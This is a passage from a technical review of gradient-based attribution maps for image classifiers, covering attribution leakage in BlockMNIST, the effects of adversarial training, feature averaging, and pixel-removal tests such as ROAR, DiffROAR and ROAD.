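For adversarial training, Shah and colleagues propose a different solution, with separate units for each position:

$$f_{\text{sep}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_i - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_i - 1)\big]$$

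When $x_1 = 1$ and the other inputs are zero, both networks output 2 and so answer +1. But in the separate network, the units for the four empty positions receive −1 and output zero, and a small change to the input doesn't activate them. The gradient is 3 on $x_1$ and zero on everything else, which is what a map explaining this one prediction should show.

Now let an attacker lower each of the first five inputs by the same amount, which is the worst L-infinity attack on either network.

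| Shift in each input | Output of pooled network | Output of separate network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.35 | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | −2 | 0 |

At a shift of 0.35, the sum $s$ drops from 1 to −0.75. The pooled network outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.25) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1.75) = -1.5$ and gives the wrong answer. In the separate network, the signal still contributes $3 \times 0.65 - 1 = 0.95$. Each of the other four positions is slightly past its threshold and contributes −0.05, so the network outputs 0.75 and gives the right answer.

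The pooled network fails early because its units add up the small changes at all five positions, including the four empty ones. In the separate network, the negative bias acts as a threshold, so a shift at an empty position has no effect until it exceeds one third. The function $g$ in the second template classifier ignored weak matches in the same way. The gradient shows the sensitivity that the attacker exploits, so in this example leakage and vulnerability to attack are the same property of the network.

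The thresholds reduce the separate network's margin on clean data to 0.032, less than a sixth of the pooled network's 0.204 for the same total size of weights. Training on clean data alone therefore gives no reason to choose the separate network. Adversarial training does, because the pooled network's margin becomes negative once the budget exceeds 0.2.

Shah and colleagues trained a linear model and networks with 10,000 hidden units on these ten-number inputs, and all of them classified every test input correctly. The linear model's gradient was necessarily the same for every input. The standard MLP's gradient could have singled out the signal, but it weighted all five positions equally, as the theorem predicts. The gradient of the robust MLP, trained with an L-infinity budget of 0.35, clearly marked the position that held the signal.

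### How much of this is proved

The theorem is about a max-margin classifier, so applying it to a trained network takes further steps. Shah and colleagues prove that a max-margin classifier with this gradient exists, but don't rule out other max-margin classifiers with different gradients. Chizat and Bach assume that training converges, without proving it. Their main theorem also requires units whose output changes smoothly, which excludes ReLU, and their version for ReLU depends on an assumption they call "arguably too strong". They also don't bound how long training has to run or how wide the network has to be. Their experiments with 1,000 ReLU units, and the 10,000-unit networks above, suggest that the theory still describes real training well.

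The dataset is also simpler than BlockMNIST because its empty blocks contain only faint noise, whereas BlockMNIST's null blocks have strokes as bright as a digit's. The theorem therefore explains why a gradient would highlight a block where the signal could have been, but not how the pattern in that block affects the map.

The argument about robust models is much less complete. It starts from the claim that adversarial training, if it converges, also converges to a max-margin classifier, with the margin measured over all perturbed inputs within the budget. Shah and colleagues cite a personal communication from Chizat for this claim, and they assume that the attack used in training always finds the worst perturbation. They couldn't work out the resulting classifier even for ten inputs without noise. They conjecture that it is $f_{\text{sep}}$ when the L-infinity budget is close to 0.5, and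 they prove in a lemma that the gradient of $f_{\text{sep}}$ is nonzero only at the signal.

Adversarially trained networks with 50,000 hidden units provide some evidence for the conjecture. Units whose input weights concentrated on a single position also had large output weights, so they influenced the prediction most. Most biases were negative. Both findings are consistent with a network of separate, thresholded units, but they don't show that the trained networks match $f_{\text{sep}}$ specifically.

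The conjecture can't be right as printed. The table shows that $f_{\text{sep}}$ fails at a shift of 0.4, so its margin for a budget near 0.5 is negative. A network with a higher threshold, built from $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_i - 1)$, still classifies every input correctly at a shift of 0.45. For networks of this form, the best negative bias is the budget multiplied by the weight. A weight of 3 and a bias of −1 therefore suit a budget of one third, which is close to the 0.35 in the experiment. The mistake doesn't undermine the explanation, because with any threshold between 0 and 1 the gradient is nonzero only on the signal.

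More recent theory gives a related reason to expect sparse gradients from adversarial training. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study two-layer ReLU networks and a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty for how much the output can change within the budget. They let the amount of data and the number of units grow while the budget shrinks to zero. In the L-infinity case, the trained networks then approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among all such classifiers, minimises

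$$\int \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the data, $[f]$ measures the network's complexity and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The L1 norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the derivatives. Penalties of this kind tend to push many values to exactly zero.

In the ten-input example, the L1 norm measures how fast each network's output in the table first falls as the five inputs decrease. Both outputs start at 2. The pooled network has a slope of 2 on each of the five inputs, so its output falls at a rate of 10. The separate network has a slope of 3 on one input and zero on the rest, so its output falls at a rate of 3, at least until the shift reaches one third.

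This theorem doesn't fill the gap in Shah and colleagues' argument. It requires data that can fall anywhere in the input space, not just in separate clusters, and it applies to budgets that approach zero, not to one near 0.35. Lunk and colleagues also say their objective matches the original form of adversarial training only for one particular loss. And a gradient can be sparse but still highlight the wrong part of the input.

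Their experiments on ordinary photographs agree with the theory. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet, L-infinity adversarial training lowered the L1 norm of the gradients and made them sparser. Training with an L2 budget did not increase sparsity by one of their measures. But most of the robust BlockMNIST models were trained with L2 budgets, and their maps also left the null block dark, so this kind of sparsity can't be the whole explanation.

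### Feature averaging

Researchers studying why neural networks are easy to attack have found a similar kind of pooling. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) showed that when data points are almost perpendicular, gradient-based training produces networks that tiny perturbations can fool, even though much more robust networks exist.

*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) compares two classifiers on data that form $K$ clusters. The cluster centres have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The averaging classifier has one unit per class, with weights that point towards the average of that class's centres. The other classifier has one unit per centre. Both are almost always right on clean data when the dimension is high enough, but an L2 attack only slightly larger than $1/\sqrt{K}$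 defeats the averaging classifier. The other classifier withstands attacks up to nearly $\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.71$, half the distance between two centres, if its units also raise their output to a power of at least 2.

With ten clusters, five in each class, an attack of size about 0.32 is enough to defeat the averaging classifier. The attacker lowers the input's component along each of the five centres in its class by just over 0.1, and raises it along each of the other five by the same amount. The total for the correct class falls from 1 to just under 0.5, and the total for the wrong class rises from 0 to just over 0.5. As in the ten-input example, small changes along features that are absent from the input add up.

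Min and Vidal conjectured that a ReLU network trained from small initial weights learns the averaging classifier. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved this in a closely related setting where only the input weights and biases are trained. After a finite number of gradient descent steps, every unit's weight vector is close to an equal mixture of all the cluster centres in its class. The network classifies clean data almost perfectly, but with $k$ clusters whose centres have length $\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ reduces its accuracy to nearly zero. Other networks can withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$.

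The proof follows training step by step. After the first step, every training example activates all the units for its class. The examples' margins also stay nearly equal throughout, so each example contributes about the same amount to each of those units. The centres therefore build up in equal proportions, and no unit specialises in one cluster.

Unlike the theorem about leakage, this result doesn't depend on training converging, but its other assumptions are demanding. The centres must be exactly perpendicular and equally long, the two classes must have similar numbers of clusters, and the learning rate and initial weights must be very small. The dimension must be of order $k^{10}$, which for ten clusters would be ten billion if the hidden constant were 1. Li and colleagues say that these requirements may be stricter than necessary, and their experiments support this. They found averaging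 with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, and also when the centres were only nearly perpendicular or differed in length.

### Ways to avoid averaging

Averaging persisted when Li and colleagues increased the number of training examples from 1,000 to 50,000, but more detailed labels helped. They prove that if each label names the cluster instead of just the class, gradient descent learns one centre per unit, and that the resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$.

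Detailed labels alone don't guarantee this outcome. Li and colleagues also construct a network that predicts the cluster labels with almost no loss, yet still mixes the centres and is as easy to attack as before. Under their assumptions, gradient descent doesn't reach this network.

The researchers checked for the effect on real images by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They retrained the last two layers of a ResNet18 on either the two merged labels or the original ten. With two labels, each group's weights resembled the average features of all five of its classes about equally, whereas with ten, each class's weights mainly resembled the average features of that class. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained from scratch on ten labels were also more robust at the two-class task than networks trained on two.

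Changing the units can also work. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) replaced ReLU with a version that raises the output to a power above 2 and rescales it, so a unit responds much less to inputs that only partly match its weights. They prove that ordinary training, without adversarial examples, then finds a classifier close to the most robust one possible. The proof covers tight clusters and a squared-error loss, not the usual classification loss.

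The training algorithm also affects what a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain gradient descent with Adam, a popular algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight. On a dataset of Gaussian clusters, two-layer ReLU networks learn a linear classifier when trained with gradient descent and a nonlinear classifier that is closer to optimal when trained with Adam. Proofs about gradient descent may therefore not apply to networks trained in other ways.

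In experiments by Li and colleagues, adversarial training only partly separated the features. It made the networks considerably more robust, though slightly less than cluster labels did, and individual units still mixed several centres. This differs from the complete separation in $f_{\text{sep}}$, although the experiments used L2 attacks and a different dataset.

### From robustness to attribution

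Li and colleagues study robustness, not attribution maps, so applying their result to leakage requires an inference. An active ReLU unit contributes its input weights, multiplied by its output weight, to the gradient. If the input weights average all the cluster centres in a class, the gradient also contains all of those centres, whichever cluster the input came from. If each centre were a pattern in a different part of an image, the attribution map would mark the location of every pattern in the class, even though the image contains only one of them.

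The two datasets differ in how their centres are arranged. In the feature-averaging work, the centres are perpendicular and each belongs to a single class. In the data of Shah and colleagues, $u^*$ and $-u^*$ can appear in the same position with opposite labels, so some centres point in opposite directions. The proof by Li and colleagues doesn't cover that case. Still, the outcome matches in the ten-input example, where averaging the five positive inputs gives a vector with 0.2 in each of the first five places and zero in the rest, which points in the same direction as the weights of the pooled unit.

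One could test this inference on BlockMNIST by training a standard network with four labels instead of two, so that "0 on top" and "0 at the bottom" are separate classes, and likewise for 1. If leakage comes from pooling the two positions, the gradient of the predicted label should mark the null block much less, even without adversarial training.

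## Removing pixels and retraining on natural images

The informative region of an ordinary photograph isn't known in advance, so researchers test attribution maps indirectly. They delete the pixels a map ranks highest and measure how much a classifier's accuracy drops. If the map is right, accuracy should fall quickly.

### Why the test needs a new network

The simplest version of this test gives the altered images to the original network. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) did this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour, the network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Yet new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information, and the original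 network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) computes an attribution map for each training and test image and replaces the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. For every test, it trains five networks from scratch on the altered training images and averages their accuracy on the altered test images.

A toy problem shows the benefit of retraining. Only four of its 16 features depended on the label, and Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked features, so the worst possible ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features were gone. The formula for the data suggests why the original model lost accuracy. All 16 features share a source of noise, so the model could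 use the 12 uninformative ones as suppressors, to cancel noise in the other four.

On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, which marks edges without using the network. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants, one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

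The poor result for plain gradients depends on their sign. When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients before ranking them, the maps did slightly better than random. Squaring changes the order only if the original ranking used their signs, so the plain version presumably ranked strongly negative derivatives last. Shah and colleagues rank pixels by absolute value, which gives the same order as squaring, so the squared-gradient result is the closest earlier comparison to theirs.

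### Comparing the two ends of the ranking

To test whether pixels with large gradients really matter more than pixels with small ones, Shah and colleagues compare the two ends of the ranking. Their measure, DiffROAR, keeps only the top-ranked $k$% of the pixels in every image, sets the rest to zero and trains a new network on the result. It then does the same with the bottom-ranked $k$% and subtracts one test accuracy from the other:

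$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k\%) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

Suppose $k$ is 10 and there are ten classes. If the network trained on the top pixels reaches 70% accuracy and the one trained on the bottom pixels reaches 55%, the score is +15 points, so the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful. If both reach 55%, the score is zero, the average for a random ranking. If the top pixels give 50% and the bottom ones 58%, the score is −8, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful. The score is always zero at $k = 100$, where both networks are trained on whole images. When $k$ is above 50, the two sets overlap (at 80 they share 60% of the image's pixels), which tends to pull the score towards zero.

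Top-ranked pixels can be informative even when the score is negative. In the last case, a model retrained on them still reaches 50% accuracy, five times the rate of guessing. DiffROAR can show that a map ranks pixels in the wrong order, but unlike BlockMNIST, it can't identify a region that contains no information.

### Scores for standard and robust models

Shah and colleagues tested MLPs with two hidden layers on SVHN and Fashion MNIST, a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet18 on ImageNet-10. They varied $k$ from 5 to 100 and averaged five runs. They compared the scores with two baselines: a random ranking and the gradient of a linear model, which ranks the pixels in the same order for every image.

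The standard models gave three different results:

- On SVHN, the MLP scored above zero at every $k$ below 100.
- On Fashion MNIST, the MLP did no better than either baseline at most values of $k$.
- On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the ResNets scored below zero, and below both baselines, when $k$ was under about 40.

Robust models scored above zero on all four datasets, and their scores rose with the perturbation budget. On SVHN at $k = 10$, robust MLPs beat the standard one by roughly 10 to 30 points. For an SVHN model trained with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, the top 5% of pixels gave about 40 points more accuracy than the bottom 5%. Kim and colleagues compared standard and robust models with ROAR in 2019, but Shah and colleagues report a much larger gap.

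Among three other convolutional networks with standard training, only DenseNet121 had a negative score at $k = 20$, about −5 points, which means its ranking was the wrong way round. InceptionV3 scored about 2 and VGG11 about 1, both close to random. Robust versions of the three networks, trained with an L-infinity budget of 6/255, scored about 15, so the advantage of robust models held for every architecture.

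The pattern held in several checks. Gradients of the loss gave negative scores for standard ResNets when $k$ was below 30 and positive scores for robust ones. Retraining with a different learning rate, momentum or weight decay did not change the conclusions on CIFAR-10.

Shah and colleagues also ranked pixels by their signed gradients, multiplied by the sign of the pixel value. On Fashion MNIST the standard MLP still matched a random ranking and the robust ones scored above zero. On CIFAR-10 the standard ResNet18 did better with signed gradients than with absolute ones when $k$ was below 50, but robust models stayed ahead. (The introduction to the same appendix states that signed gradients fail for robust models too, which contradicts these results.)

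Without retraining, the ResNets behaved as before, but the standard MLPs now passed, as did the robust ones. Shah and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the unfamiliar look of masked images, which may disrupt some networks more than others. That is a reason to retrain, but part of the difference between standard and robust MLPs appears only with retrained networks.

### What a retrained network shows about the original

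ROAR and DiffROAR are meant to show which pixels the original network relied on, but they measure the accuracy of retrained networks. Shah and colleagues call this the major limitation of both methods. They assume that a retrained network learns the same features as the original, citing findings that networks with the same architecture tend to learn similar features.

That evidence concerns networks trained on the same kind of images. A network trained on only a tenth of the pixels may have to use whatever is left, including patterns that the original network didn't use. The formal definition of DiffROAR doesn't require the networks to be similar, since it takes the best accuracy that any network of the given architecture could reach. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes the ROAR result as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, because the test never measures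 the particular model.

A high score for a robust model therefore shows that its gradient identifies pixels from which a network can learn the label, but not that the robust model used those pixels. A correct map for a standard network could also get a negative score if the network depends on faint patterns that are hard to learn from isolated pixels.

Redundancy causes a separate problem. Suppose the left and right halves of every image each determine the label, and a network reads only the left half. A perfect map ranks the left half first, but at $k = 50$ the retrained networks classify perfectly from either half, so the map scores zero. A map that ranks the right half first also scores zero, although it credits only pixels the network ignores. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the problem with an extreme case, a dataset in which every feature is positive for one class and negative for the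 other.

Hooker and colleagues hoped to detect redundancy by removing more and more pixels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy of the information disappears. That works in their toy problem, but photographs contain a lot of partial redundancy, since a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 63.53% accuracy. Redundancy pushes scores towards zero, so it could explain the Fashion MNIST result more easily than the ResNets' negative scores.

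### Class information in the shape of the mask

The pattern of deleted pixels can itself reveal an image's class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a two-class problem in which the object is on the left in one class and on the right in the other. A good map ranks the object's pixels first. Removing them leaves a blank patch where the object was, and a retrained network can classify the image by the patch's position. Accuracy doesn't drop, so ROAR scores a good map poorly.

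DiffROAR has the same weakness. With a good map, the 20% of pixels ranked lowest would all lie away from the object, mostly in the other half of the image, and their position would reveal the class. Networks trained on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels would both classify every image correctly, so the score would be zero.

Rong and colleagues express the leak in terms of mutual information $I$, the amount that one variable reveals about another. For an altered image $x'$, a mask $M$ and a class $C$,

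$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. In the example, the remaining pixels add nothing once the mask is known, so the first term on the right is 0. The mask reveals which of the two classes is correct, so the second term is 1 bit. The third term is what the mask would add once the altered image is known, and it is 0 because the blank patch already reveals the mask. The total is 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling made the patch invisible, the third term would be 1 bit and the total would be 0, as it should be for an image without its object.

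In practice, the masks leak a lot of class information. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Shah and colleagues argue that the filling can't affect DiffROAR because they fill every image the same way. As a check, they replaced the zeros with random noise on CIFAR-10 and got the same results. But the mask still differs from image to image, and a network can probably tell random noise from real pixels, which have smooth surroundings. Subtracting one accuracy from the other removes the leak only if the top and bottom masks reveal the same amount of information.

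*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that the gradients of robust models concentrate on the edges in an image, while those of standard models look like noise. A robust model's top-ranked pixels could therefore trace the object's outline, and *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that the shape of an object's mask helps predict its class. This could raise robust models' DiffROAR scores, although the published results don't show by how much. The extra accuracy wouldn't be entirely spurious, because an outline is real information about the object.

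To reduce the leak, Rong and colleagues fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each get a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, the method solves for all of them together. This makes the filled pixels much harder to recognise as filled.

The new filling made the test more consistent. Removing the most important pixels first should rank attribution methods similarly to removing the least important first. The rank correlation between the two orders rose from −0.01 with a fixed filling to 0.61 with the new one. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. The final method, remove-and-debias (ROAD), therefore skips retraining and takes about 1% of the computing time. It also tests the original network,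 which avoids assuming that a retrained one learns the same features.

### Why smooth maps do better

Removal tests also favour maps whose important pixels lie close together. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported an early sign of this on CIFAR-10, where smoothing one method's maps improved their ROAR result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) studied the effect systematically in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they revised for a 2026 workshop.

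They first deleted pixels in two ways that use no information about any network. On photographs of 200 bird species, they removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, then retrained the network.

| Share of image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

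ROAR removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, retrains the network, and treats a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of a better explanation. A network can guess a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but it cannot guess a whole head covered by a rectangle. ROAR therefore scores a randomly placed rectangle as a far better explanation than randomly scattered pixels, even though both are chosen at random.

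Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across datasets, methods and removal levels, and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. ROAD's filling hides the mask from the network but doesn't change which pixels are removed.

They didn't test DiffROAR, but the same effect should influence it. A noisy map scatters its top and bottom pixels over the whole image, so both sets give a similar picture and the score stays near zero. In a smooth map, the two sets form separate patches that can differ greatly in content. A smooth map that didn't depend on the network and always ranked the centre first would probably score well, because photographers tend to put the object there. Shah and colleagues compared their maps with random and linear rankings, but not with an edge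 filter or a central blob.

Part of the gap between standard and robust models may therefore reflect how smooth their maps are. But smoothness doesn't easily explain why standard ResNets score below zero, since scattered pixels alone would give a score near zero.

### Whether the gap survives other tests

DiffROAR found a large gap between standard and robust models, but the gap is small or inconsistent when measured with ROAD. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) make the closest comparison in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, where they scored maps on 1,000 test images per dataset that all their models classified correctly. Higher scores mean that performance fell faster as ROAD replaced the top-ranked pixels.

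| Method and model | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, standard | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Plain gradient, robust | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients, standard | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients, robust | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

Robust models score higher in only three of the six comparisons, although Bhusal and colleagues write that they typically do. For plain gradients, the difference is never more than 0.03. The Imagenette result is weaker evidence because adversarial training barely worked on that dataset, where the robust model withstood attacks on 12.2% of the images, compared with 1.6% for the standard one. On CIFAR-10, the robust model withstood attacks on 54.3% of the images, and its maps scored higher with both methods.

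Results on traffic signs are more mixed. *Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied ROAD to plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. On German signs, robust models had the least faithful maps of all the models trained. On American signs, removing a standard ResNet's top-ranked pixels hardly changed its accuracy, so its maps were nearly useless by this measure. A robust ResNet's plain gradients did clearly better. With VGG-16, the robust model's maps improved when the training budget rose from 0.01 to 0.1, which agrees with the DiffROAR results.

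These comparisons use ROAD across different networks, but Rong and colleagues designed it to compare attribution methods on one network. If filled-in pixels easily disrupt a standard network, its accuracy will drop quickly whichever pixels are removed first, and its maps will look better than they are. Scoring a random ranking on each network and subtracting the result would separate this sensitivity from the quality of the maps. ROAD also doesn't compare the top-ranked pixels with any others, so it can't show whether the bottom-ranked ones would have mattered more.

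As further alternatives, *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the classifier to make altered images less unfamiliar to it, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) aims for a result that doesn't depend on the coordinates used to describe an image. Neither settles the comparison between standard and robust models. Removal tests in general are still sensitive to how they are set up. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, finds that popular measures, including ROAD, give inconsistent results across models, datasets and stages of training. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists three choices that can alter the outcome: the size of the removed regions, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted or the true class.

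The best support for a real difference between the two kinds of model therefore comes from tests that don't rank methods by deleting pixels, above all BlockMNIST. In another such test, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that robust models are relatively insensitive to noise on a distractor, the part of an image that doesn't determine the label. It also found that on small ImageNet pictures, gradients looked more like meaningful image structure as robustness increased, but only up to a point. Excessively robust models lost both accuracy and this resemblance. DiffROAR didn't detect this limit, as its scores kept rising with every increase in budget that Shah and colleagues tried.

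## Which kinds of training reduce the error, and why

On BlockMNIST, gradient attributions for standard models highlighted both the digit and the meaningless square, while those for models adversarially trained with PGD highlighted mainly the digit. Shah and colleagues left open how adversarial training has this effect. Adversarial training usually makes a network harder to attack, but it also makes its gradients smaller and its output less curved. Other training methods target only one of these properties, so comparing them can show which one matters.

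### A leakage score for eight kinds of training

Yang and colleagues made this comparison on BlockMNIST, using MLPs with two hidden layers. They compute an Integrated Gradients map with a black baseline, keep only the part in the null block, and average its L2 norm over the images:

$$\text{leakage} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert IG_{\text{null}}(x) \rVert_2$$

A map that ignored the square would score 0. Positive and negative attributions can't cancel in this score because it uses their norm. For example, attributions of 3 and −3 sum to zero, but their norm is 4.2.

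Besides standard, FGSM and PGD training, the comparison includes five changes to standard training:

- SoftPlus units replace the sharp bend of a ReLU with a smooth curve.
- The Hessian penalty discourages curvature, measured by second derivatives.
- The input-gradient penalty discourages a large gradient of the correct class's logit.
- IG-SUM penalises the attributions that Integrated Gradients assigns to the change from an image to its adversarial version.
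- The marginal-density penalty, which Yang and colleagues propose, discourages a large gradient in a combination of all the logits.

| Training | Leakage | Accuracy | Accuracy under L2 attack | Accuracy under L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 99.12% | 73.57% | 0.00% |
| FGSM | 3.324 | 99.02% | 87.48% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 2.313 | 98.97% | 92.75% | 28.05% |
| SoftPlus units | 3.533 | 98.52% | 67.95% | 0.02% |
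| Hessian penalty | 4.258 | 98.48% | 80.06% | 0.00% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 3.461 | 94.56% | 83.46% | 21.14% |
| IG-SUM | 3.497 | 92.87% | 82.11% | 22.73% |
| Marginal-density penalty | 2.259 | 93.05% | 85.41% | 29.36% |

Both attacks have a budget of 0.3, but the L-infinity attack is much stronger. Changing all 1,568 pixels by 0.3 gives an L2 norm of 11.9, about 40 times the L2 budget.

PGD training lowers the score by 37% and the marginal-density penalty lowers it by 38%, so neither removes the leakage. PGD training reduces accuracy by 0.15 points, while the penalty reduces it by about 6 points.

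Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. Yang and colleagues also trained the MLP with two other ways of computing their penalty. All three formulas are mathematically equal, because the difference between two gradients is the gradient of the difference, but the resulting models scored 2.259, 2.289 and 2.483. Numerical error and chance in training can therefore shift the score by about 0.2, and the improvements from SoftPlus, IG-SUM and the input-gradient penalty are all within that range.

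### Curvature and resistance to attack

Since SoftPlus units and the Hessian penalty didn't help, Yang and colleagues conclude that high curvature isn't the cause of leakage. The template classifier supports this conclusion because it leaks even though it is linear and so has no curvature. The Hessian penalty even raised the score by 16%, possibly because a network needs bends to ignore weak matches. The thresholded units that avoid leakage in the ten-input example are flat up to a point and steep beyond it, and a curvature penalty discourages that shape.

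Greater resistance to attack does not guarantee less leakage. The input-gradient penalty raised accuracy under the L-infinity attack from 0% to 21% but hardly changed the leakage. With a ResNet-18, the same penalty raised accuracy under the L2 attack from 39.46% to 89.69%, while leakage fell only from 4.113 to 3.969. With a VGG11, another convolutional network, both accuracy under attack and leakage rose, from 79.54% to 84.72% and from 3.418 to 3.792 respectively.

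Still, the two models that leak least also best withstand the L-infinity attack, so leakage and resistance to attack may be related. But less leakage doesn't always come with more resistance. Yang and colleagues varied the norm in their own penalty from $p = 1.2$ to $p = 2.8$. Low values, which favour sparse gradients, reduced leakage more, while high values gave better accuracy and more resistance to attack.

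FGSM training has a simpler explanation. Yang and colleagues point out that it resembles training with a gradient penalty, because a small FGSM step raises the loss roughly in proportion to the gradient's L1 norm. The FGSM-trained model here also had 0% accuracy under the L-infinity attack, so its maps are weak evidence of how a robust model behaves.

### Why one gradient penalty would work better than another

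The marginal-density penalty comes from reading a classifier as a model of the images themselves. If $e^{f_i(x)}$, the exponential of the logit for class $i$, is proportional to the joint probability density of image $x$ and class $i$, then the sum over all classes is proportional to the density of $x$ alone. The gradient of its logarithm is

$$\nabla_x \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)} = \sum_i p_i(x)\,\nabla_x f_i(x)$$

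where $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to class $i$. The penalty is the norm of this weighted average. By contrast, the input-gradient penalty covers only the logit of the labelled class. Yang and colleagues argue that it leaves the other logits free to respond to features such as the square, so leakage survives.

This explanation is incomplete because the two penalties are almost the same for confident predictions. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, that class's gradient has a weight of 0.99 in the average and all the others share 0.01. The penalties differ when the network is unsure, as it is early in training. The difference in leakage may arise then, but the published experiments don't test this.

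### What the leakage score misses

The score depends on the scale of the logits: doubling every logit doubles the score without changing any predicted label. This matters for comparisons with robust models, which tend to be less confident. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports typical confidences on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images of 60 to 70% for robust networks and often 95% or more for standard ones. With ten classes and the remaining probability spread evenly, the top logit must lead the others by 5.1 for 95% confidence and by 2.8 for 65% confidence. The lead is 45% smaller in the second case, so a change of scale alone could produce a drop as large as PGD's 37%.

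Shah and colleagues' measure, the share of top-ranked pixels that fall in the null block, doesn't change if all the logits double. This share was much lower for robust models, so adversarial training does move attribution from the null block to the digit. Dividing the null block's norm by the norm of the whole map would make Yang and colleagues' score independent of scale too.

The score also depends on only one logit, while the prediction depends on differences between logits. Adding the same function of the image to every logit changes all their gradients but none of the probabilities. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Such shifts would not change a score based on the difference between the two highest logits.

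Black pixels always score zero in these maps, so the leakage score can't detect a digit's outline leaking onto the dark pixels around the square's strokes. A low score means the strokes get little attribution, but the plain gradient could still be high elsewhere in the block.

These limits help explain why Shah and colleagues saw no leakage in Integrated Gradients maps of their robust models, whereas Yang and colleagues measured leakage in theirs at 63% of the standard model's score. A region with an unnormalised norm of 2.3 may look dark next to a much brighter digit. The PGD model was also only moderately robust, with 28% accuracy under the L-infinity attack, and a more robust one might leak less.

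### Editing a trained network

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* reduces the same score without adversarial training. The method takes an image with the square and a copy without it, and adjusts one layer so that the features of the first image produce the layer output of the second. It does this by adding a rank-one matrix (the product of a column and a row) to the layer's weights, chosen to change the layer's other responses as little as possible. The static version always edits the last layer, while the dynamic version uses attributions to estimate which layer's edit would help most and repeats the choice as the network changes.

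| Model | Cleaned images used | Leakage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 3.597 | 99.17% |
| IG-SUM | – | 3.417 | 94.14% |
| Fine-tuned | 20 | 2.929 | 98.67% |
| Static edit | 1 | 2.655 | 98.97% |
| Dynamic edit | 1 | 2.417 | 99.03% |

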